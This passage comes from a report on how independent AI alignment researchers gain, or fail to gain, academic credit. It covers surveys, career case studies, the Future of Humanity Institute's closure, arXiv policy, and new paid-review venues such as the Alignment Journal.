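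This changes the calculation for researchers deciding whether to turn a post into a paper. The earlier example assumed that the paper was worth nothing to a safety funder, but a paper can help someone get a salaried safety job. If language models have cut conversion to 50 hours, and the person would work 50 hours for the improvement in their job prospects, the paper is worth writing even if they don't want an academic career, and they gain an academic record as a side effect. A theorist on a personal grant has less reason to write the paper, because their next grant depends on a fund manager who already reads the Alignment Forum.

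Kidd also thought that many people should "stay in academia, get your bachelor's, get your PhD", because fellows with research experience did much better on his programme. MATS competes with universities for the same people, so he has no obvious motive to give this advice.

### The AE Studio survey

The other large survey of the field comes from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In the spring of 2024 it posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, and about 125 alignment researchers completed it. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that most respondents were under 30, about 40 per cent had worked in the field for two years or more, and 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The findings mostly concern personality, politics and research priorities, and don't cover publications or past jobs.

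Respondents who chose to name their employer came from about two dozen organisations. Only four were universities or groups inside one: Carnegie Mellon, a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, Dalhousie University, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most of the rest were non-profits and training programmes, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The invitation was posted on LessWrong and would have missed professors who never read it, so the list shows where the site's regulars work, not where all alignment research happens.

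One reader disputed even that, in the comments under AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The reader had given up on the questionnaire because it was long, and suspected that those who finished were mostly junior and often not fully employed. The company replied that about 80 per cent were receiving funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for over a year. The survey's reward weakens that answer because it favoured funded people. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and it defined eligible researchers as those with grant funding.

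One result relevant to lock-in is that most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, although they thought their colleagues did. By their own estimates in 2024, most had time to finish a doctorate, so short forecasts apparently gave them no reason to skip papers. Those who did skip papers may have acted on the shorter forecasts they attributed to their colleagues, or they may have had other reasons. Forecasts have probably shortened since.

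### Six careers

The table shows the moves of six individuals, based on public professional pages. They moved in different directions, and four of them have already appeared in this report as authors or commentators.

| Researcher | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | Safety non-profit | Doctoral study at Duke, then Carnegie Mellon |
| Alex Turner | Doctorate at Oregon State | Postdoctoral post at Berkeley, then Google DeepMind |
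| Daniel Murfet | Permanent lectureship at Melbourne | Timaeus, a non-profit |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Independent research | Two non-profits, with academic roles alongside |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, then independent research | Google DeepMind |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Doctoral study, then MATS | Head of Apollo Research, a non-profit he co-founded |

Oesterheld's career comes closest to the path that should be hard if the lock-in argument is right. He worked on decision theory at a non-profit, wrote about it on his own blog and on the forums, and then began a doctorate with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who now directs a lab at Carnegie Mellon on cooperation between AI systems. But Oesterheld had also been writing for journals, and one of his articles, on how computer programs that can read each other's code might cooperate, appeared in Theory and Decision, a peer-reviewed journal. His case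 is evidence that time in the independent ecosystem need not keep a researcher out of academia, but it doesn't show what would have happened if he had written only blog posts.

Turner stayed in the university system while he built his forum reputation. After his doctorate, he became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and then took a job at a company. His degree and NeurIPS paper gave a university the evidence it expected, regardless of how it viewed his posts.

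Murfet moved in the opposite direction. He was a lecturer in mathematics at the University of Melbourne, known for his work in algebraic geometry and homological algebra. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal on whose editorial board he sits, equates his rank there with a tenured professorship in the United States. He is now head of research at Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. The theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. MATS alumni co-founded Timaeus a few years after their training, and Murfet was a mentor on the winter 2023–24 programme.

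Murfet still has a doctorate, a long list of reviewed papers and academic referees, which a forum author lacks. However, he may not find a permanent university post if he wants one again.

Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, worked outside academia for years and developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, largely in long mathematical posts on the Alignment Forum. The theory extends the standard account of learning from evidence to cases where the truth is not among the hypotheses an agent can consider. Kosoy now directs AI research at ALTER and is principal research scientist at CORAL, both non-profits, and joined the Alignment Journal's senior editorial board alongside professors from MIT, Stanford and University College London. Kosoy has also described, in a LessWrong profile, doctoral study at the Technion, an Israeli university, on the same research that the non-profits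 support.

Kosoy's doctoral place is stronger evidence of academic standing than the editorship, because a university had to agree that research first published on a forum could lead to a degree. Editing a journal is normally a mark of standing in academia, but philanthropic donors fund this one and people from the alignment community run it, so the appointment reflects Kosoy's reputation among alignment researchers. A university would probably count it as service.

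Nanda has no doctorate. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and now leads a team at Google DeepMind. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of research into the inner workings of neural networks, has no undergraduate degree. Kidd called them prodigies, and most people cannot plan a career on their example. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, a less famous case, describes on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* having no academic background and finding contract work after the programme. Companies and start-ups can hire such people immediately, but almost no computer science department would consider them for a professorship, whatever they had published.

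Hobbhahn created his own job by co-founding Apollo Research. He joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and published several pieces on LessWrong about the inner workings of neural networks. He told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders got to know and trust each other there. The forum posts and contacts were enough to start the organisation without a journal article.

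All six have public biographies because their careers went well. None of them went from publishing only on forums to a faculty post, and there seems to be no widely known example of anyone who did.

### When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

People usually choose when to leave a job, which makes it hard to tell what options they had, but staff at an institute that closes don't have that choice. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was one of the first university groups to study risks from advanced AI. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

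FHI's researchers make a rough comparison group for forum authors. Many posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, but they also had a university affiliation, and most of the senior ones had doctorates and reviewed publications. If a lack of these credentials were all that kept alignment researchers out of academic careers, most of FHI's staff should have moved to other universities.

| Researcher or group | Left FHI | Next position |
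|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2021 | Became an independent non-profit |
| Jan Kulveit | Before the closure | Research group at Charles University, Prague |
| Owain Evans | Before the closure | Truthful AI, a non-profit |
| Toby Ord | At the closure | Another research group at Oxford |
| Anders Sandberg | At the closure | Institute for Futures Studies, Stockholm |
| Nick Bostrom | At the closure | A non-profit he founded |

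Alignment researchers who have moved split fairly evenly between non-profits and universities or research institutes. Bostrom, a former Oxford professor and the author of a bestselling book on AI, surely had academic options but chose a non-profit. Working outside a university is therefore poor evidence that a researcher lacks the papers to get a university job.

The table includes only well-known people, and nobody seems to have published a full list of where FHI's staff went. The hiring freeze had been pushing people out for more than three years before FHI closed, and those with the best alternatives probably left first.

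FHI also shows that a university post is not necessarily secure. Its researchers depended on outside grants and fixed-term contracts, much like people at a non-profit, and their faculty could stop them from raising money. An independent researcher who took such a post would gain an academic title and library access, but little more security.

### Choice and constraint

No dataset tracks independent alignment researchers who tried to enter academia. MATS records where its alumni ended up but does not publish how many applied to universities or how many of those were rejected. Any judgement about whether researchers work outside academia by choice or because they could not get in has to rely on indirect evidence.

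Most of that evidence points to choice, at least for people with strong records. MATS reports that more than 200 of its alumni work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, a policy research organisation. Some of the field's best-known researchers have also worked in government. Paul Christiano, whose early alignment writing was largely on blogs, has been head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at its British counterpart before co-founding a non-profit. Both had worked at OpenAI first. People who move between such employers are not stuck in grant-funded work, even if they may have no chance of a professorship.

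The 2024 survey allows a rough estimate of how many people the lock-in argument describes. Of its 72 respondents, 21 (29 per cent) were doing alignment research independently, and 20 per cent of the whole sample had a doctorate. If doctorates were equally common among the independent researchers, about four of them had one. For those four, a thin publication record could be the main barrier to a university post. The other 17 or so would first need a place on a doctoral programme, where admissions committees expect a much shorter publication record than a committee hiring a professor does.

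Four in 72 is about 6 per cent, and not all four will have wanted to leave. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because people who have just finished a doctorate may be more or less likely than others to work alone. It also leaves out people who never took part in a training programme, who probably have fewer contacts and papers than MATS alumni. Even so, it suggests that people kept from leaving by their publication record alone are a small minority of the field.

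Limits on career choice are easier to see among people whom safety employers turn down. Kidd said that many people do some retraining and then cannot get hired, even though safety organisations are growing fast; he reported that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. Rejected applicants can live on short grants for a while or take a programming job. In the winter of 2023–24, 21 per cent of MATS scholars said that without the programme they might have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and 24 per cent said they might have been doing independent alignment research without a mentor.

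None of the comments that MATS published is from someone whom a university rejected because of where they had published. The closest to an account of being stuck is from a respondent to the 2024 survey who had applied for years to every AI safety job that fitted their circumstances. They had found living on short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that they would make much difference in the field. As far as their account goes, safety employers had kept turning them down.

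## Preprint servers and new journals as routes to academic credit

People whom safety employers keep turning down have the most to gain from a publication record that universities recognise. Alignment researchers have tried to make that record easier to build by moving forum posts onto arXiv and running their own review schemes and journals.

### Getting a forum post onto arXiv

A new author needs an endorsement from someone who already posts papers in the same field, and must also get past moderation. Until January 2026, newcomers with a university email address didn't need a personal endorsement. The change affected few independent researchers, as most had no such address. Endorsers don't review the paper, so finding one depends mainly on whom the author knows.

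Volunteer moderators then screen the paper itself. In 2022 Neel Nanda printed his grokking post to a PDF and submitted it. arXiv refused it as a "blog post", a type of content it does not accept. It then refused a typeset version without giving a reason, although one of its moderators had reportedly liked the analysis. The following January, arXiv accepted the conference paper that grew out of the post. Steven Byrnes hired someone to turn his series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF, and arXiv refused that too. He suspected that the layout, the casual tone or the mix of disciplines was the reason, and put it on OSF, an open repository, instead.

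Other authors had no trouble. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said submitting one usually took under 15 minutes. David Manheim had posted papers there without a university affiliation, including one he considered poorly researched. These few anecdotes come from one comment thread, and people whose work arXiv refused had more reason to comment. Formatting explains some of the refusals but not Nanda's second one. Manheim guessed that arXiv would accept any alignment post with more than about 100 karma on LessWrong, but it refused Nanda's, which had more than that.

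On 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Workshop review would generally not count. Moderators had previously accepted good papers of both kinds at their discretion, but language models had made such papers quick to write, and the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Other sections, such as mathematics, decide for themselves whether to adopt the same rule.

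| Forum work | Can it go on arXiv before peer review? |
|---|---|
| Experiments on a model | Yes, if written as a paper |
| Theorems about agents or learning | Yes |
| Research agendas and arguments about AI risk | Not in computer science |
| Overviews of a research area | Not in computer science |
| Informal notes and essay series | Probably not |

The rule hurts conceptual authors most, because in computer science they now need an acceptance before they can post a position paper as a preprint, and the NeurIPS position track accepts few papers. Issa Rice and Manheim's preprint on why people work on the foundations of alignment would probably count as a position paper today. Writing up one's best work each year as a preprint used to be an easy way to keep an academic career possible. Archives such as PhilPapers, which serves philosophers, still take this work, but few machine learning researchers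 look there.

### What machine-written papers do to these signals

Now that language models can write and typeset academic prose, an arXiv listing is weaker evidence of effort. The models affect conferences too. In 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to an ICLR workshop, and reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, classed about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-written. The software makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a share that large.

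A worked example shows how a flood of weak papers changes what an acceptance is worth. Suppose that a share *g* of submissions are good, and that reviewers accept 60 per cent of the good ones and 13 per cent of the rest. The chance that an accepted paper is good is then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.60\,g}{0.60\,g+0.13\,(1-g)}$$

| Illustrative outcome | Before the flood | After it |
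|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions that are good | 25% | 15% |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 20% |
| Share of accepted papers that are good | 61% | 45% |

After the flood of submissions, the conference looks more selective, but its accepted papers are worse on average. If moderators let nearly everything through, the share of good papers among preprints falls from 25 to 15 per cent, a drop of two-fifths, compared with about a quarter for accepted papers. Committees would therefore have more reason than before to insist on peer review, which would hurt researchers who post preprints without going on to publish them in peer-reviewed venues.

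The example assumes that reviewers stay as accurate as they were, but AI could make them more or less accurate. AAAI, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI report to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reports above the human ones on six of nine measures, according to the Alignment Journal, whose organisers looked at such experiments while planning their own tools. The AI reports' largest advantage was in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was weak judgement of novelty and significance, and only 13.8 per cent said that the AI report had changed their evaluation. A tool like this might well have caught the faulty step that Open Philanthropy's reviewer found in a MIRI proof, but it would have helped much less with the reviewers' main difficulty, seeing why MIRI's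 questions mattered.

AI can also improve human reviews. At ICLR 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 reviews and privately sent reviewers suggested changes. Of those who received suggestions, 27 per cent revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons evaluators preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time.

Conferences have not settled on one policy for reviewers' use of language models, however. For 2026, ICML had one policy that banned them and another that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish prose. It matched papers to reviewers by policy. Two ICML papers from that year may therefore have had different kinds of review, and a search committee could not tell this from a CV.

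### Earlier attempts to review informal work

Chris Olah, Shan Carter and others founded the journal Distill in 2017 to formally publish unconventional machine learning work as interactive web articles, each with peer review and a DOI. It also published some conceptual safety work, including a 2019 article by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell arguing that AI safety needs social scientists. The editors paused it in July 2021 and have not restarted it. They were volunteers, many of them exhausted, and they had come to think that most authors would do better to publish on their own sites. Distill's articles drew many readers and citations, so the format worked for authors, but the journal failed because it needed more editing than the volunteers could sustain.

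In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began a smaller experiment on the Alignment Forum, picking posts and reviewing them at length, much as a referee would. They published at least two reviews, one of a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on computing power and one of a research agenda by Abram Demski, but the project never became a regular service. The reviews were forum posts with no decision to accept or reject, so Kokotajlo and Demski received criticism but nothing a university would count.

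LessWrong's annual review, which began in 2019, has lasted longer. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them and vote on a ranking. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka suggested using the review of 2021's posts as a stopgap for peer review in alignment, because many researchers had told him they wanted more peer review. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts that year. Rohin Shah doubted this would work. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about which research is worth doing, and he rarely saw forum commenters engage with technical details. He already gave authors detailed feedback in private, and thought writing it for the public would take perhaps ten times the work.

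Shah's objection concerns reviewers' time and skill, which money can partly buy. ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment, tried paying for both when it published the proceedings of its 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY. It offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and another $200 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. This cost about $850 a paper, according to the Alignment Journal, a sister project. The organisers had feared that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the summaries, but few did. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. Nobody ran an unpaid comparison, so it is unclear whether the money improved the reviews.

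In one ODYSSEY paper, Demski builds on the decision theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai developed on LessWrong. He tries to define a fair decision problem, meaning one that penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He also proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that follows Dai's version of the theory would not want to rewrite itself. An agreed definition of fairness would help provide the neutral measure of success that Wolfgang Schwarz found missing from *Functional Decision Theory*.

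Daniel Herrmann wrote in his review summary that the paper's theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He added that the framework is tailored to one theory and less suited to comparing it with rivals. A philosophy department could learn a good deal about the paper from a half-page summary like this, even if nobody there had heard of the conference.

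### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who organise the Alignment Journal, took over the paid reviews and the public summaries when they announced it in early 2026. They wanted to publish work that needs stricter checking than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference. Eight senior editors, most with university posts, decide what to publish. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The journal also has smaller support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research.

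An author must first post the paper, under their own name, on one of five preprint servers, including arXiv and PhilPapers. If it passes an editor's initial check, the journal lists it publicly and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, but the journal plans to publish their names by default once the editors accept the paper. One reviewer then writes a public summary called a reviewer abstract. Authors who can't agree to its wording may withdraw the paper.

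The Alignment Journal's draft pay scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page. It doubles that sum for an excellent review, adds $100 for each week saved on a four-week deadline, and pays $300 for the reviewer abstract. A reviewer who wrote an excellent report on a 20-page paper two weeks early, along with the abstract, would earn

$$2\times(100+20\times20)+2\times100+300=\$1{,}500$$

The organisers thought it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 a paper, roughly three and a half times what ODYSSEY's reviews cost. They compared this with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

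*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) at first took submissions only by invitation, then opened them to everyone on 22 October. That day its home page listed four papers under review and none published, and it appears to have accepted none by early December. Volunteers or invited reviewers had filled three of the nine reviewer places on the four papers.

One of the four papers takes up the fear, which Yudkowsky described on LessWrong in 2009, that human values are fragile, so an AI system pursuing a close approximation of them could still bring disaster. It models an agent that passes an idealised alignment test before it starts to act, and derives conditions under which the agent's training would still let through a goal that drives human value below a chosen level. The paper shows how an old forum argument can become something a referee can check.

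### Which forum posts would qualify

The Alignment Journal requires a submission to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Its examples include theorems, impossibility results, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want failed attempts at formalisation, if the author can explain the failure, and they do not require strict novelty. They reject some kinds of work without review, including benchmark papers, most position essays, surveys without deep synthesis, and descriptions of a model's internals that make no formal claim.

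The table applies these rules to works with familiar histories. The outcomes are guesses, and they don't account for some of these works having since appeared elsewhere.

| Work | Probable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy's posts on infra-Bayesianism | Review | Theorems that apply to many kinds of learner |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | Review, then demands for a proof | Welcome topic, but an unproved claim about a theorem |
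| Scott Garrabrant's Goodhart taxonomy | Uncertain | Useful categories, with little that could be wrong |
| Nanda's grokking post | Uncertain | A general claim based on one small network |
| The logit lens | Rejection without review | A finding about one model, with no formal claim |
| "Simulators" | Rejection without review | An essay with no technical result |

The journal therefore serves mathematical theorists best. It offers less to the essayists, who also can no longer post to arXiv's computer science section without peer review. The journal requires a preprint, but its editors make exceptions for types of paper that the usual server does not allow, so conceptual writers can still submit. It has less to offer people who write very speculative philosophy. Asked about such work when the journal was announced, one organiser answered that even a slight impression of softness could hurt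 a new journal in a technical field.

### What a university committee would need to see

Before giving full credit to a paper in the journal, a committee would probably want to know that standard databases index the journal, that its reviewers reject many submissions, and that researchers outside alignment respect it.

The organisers plan to give every paper a DOI and to register the journal for an ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical. Scopus, one of the main citation databases, normally considers a journal only after two years of publication. An impact factor takes longer. If the first papers appear in 2027, a standard impact factor would count citations made in 2029 to papers from 2027 and 2028, and would come out in 2030. A department that used a formula like the one at Loyola University Chicago could not score those papers until then.

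The journal has not yet published enough decisions to show how selective it is. Its organisers have considered setting a fairly low bar for acceptance and giving awards to the best papers. They recognise that editors would then decide which papers get most of the prestige, and would do so less transparently than reviewers do. A committee might read acceptance without an award as a low grade.

The journal can draw on the reputations of the people attached to it. Its advisers include Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in 2026. A mathematician on a university committee would know at least one of those names. There is also a precedent in Quantum, a physics journal about ten years old that publishes papers hosted on arXiv and has earned a good standing among physicists. But Quantum's founders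 started with a large academic field whose members already reviewed one another's papers.

Some evaluators would give credit immediately. A forum author with a first accepted paper, for example, would have something to enter in the required category of the DFG's CV form. A computer science department that follows CSRankings would gain nothing from the paper, because journal papers do not raise its score.

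The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) offers a compromise that could suit machine learning committees better. Its papers have always been journal articles that authors also present at a conference. On 29 October it replaced its single yearly deadline with year-round submissions, partly because the deadline had led it to assign reviewers by availability more than expertise. Authors will still present accepted papers at the next conference, so they keep a credential that computer scientists recognise. The Alignment Journal's organisers chose to start without a conference because of the work involved and because they wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

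Authors who publish in the Alignment Journal can't then publish the same paper elsewhere. Suppose that it accepts half of suitable submissions, and that a committee gives such a paper a third of the credit of a NeurIPS paper. One submission is then worth 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17 of a NeurIPS paper. An experimenter with a 25 per cent chance at NeurIPS should therefore submit there first, while a theorist with an 8 per cent chance in the position track should prefer the journal. The Unjournal, which mostly evaluates economics and policy research, publishes its evaluations and lets authors submit the paper to a traditional journal afterwards, according to its *For research authors*. Those authors risk only having a bad review made public, but they don't gain a publication.

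### How the organisers think the journal could fail

In their first announcement, the organisers warned that poor execution could create a bottleneck where people chase status, make good alignment work harder to find, or waste researchers' time. They promised to publish figures on speed, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's response and the editors' assessment justified it. Accepted papers will stay online whatever happens, so links to them on researchers' CVs will keep working.

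They also listed ways in which paying reviewers could go wrong:

- Reviewers may suspect that favourable reports earn more, or resent an editor's judgement of their work.
- Editors may pay their friends better.
- Academics elsewhere may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.
- Many government employees, and some foreign students, may not accept payment at all, though they can direct it to a charity.

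The third risk matters most for academic credit, because a committee that distrusts the journal's reviewers will not count its papers. The organisers say they would change or scrap the payments if the payments had bad effects. When someone asked whether an AI company might fund the journal, one organiser answered that direct support would not be worth the risk of bias.

The journal could run short of money and reviewers if it succeeds. If authors submitted 5 per cent of the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues counted in 2022, the journal would receive about 107 papers. Reviewing them at $3,000 each would cost about $320,000 and require 210 to 320 reviewer reports.
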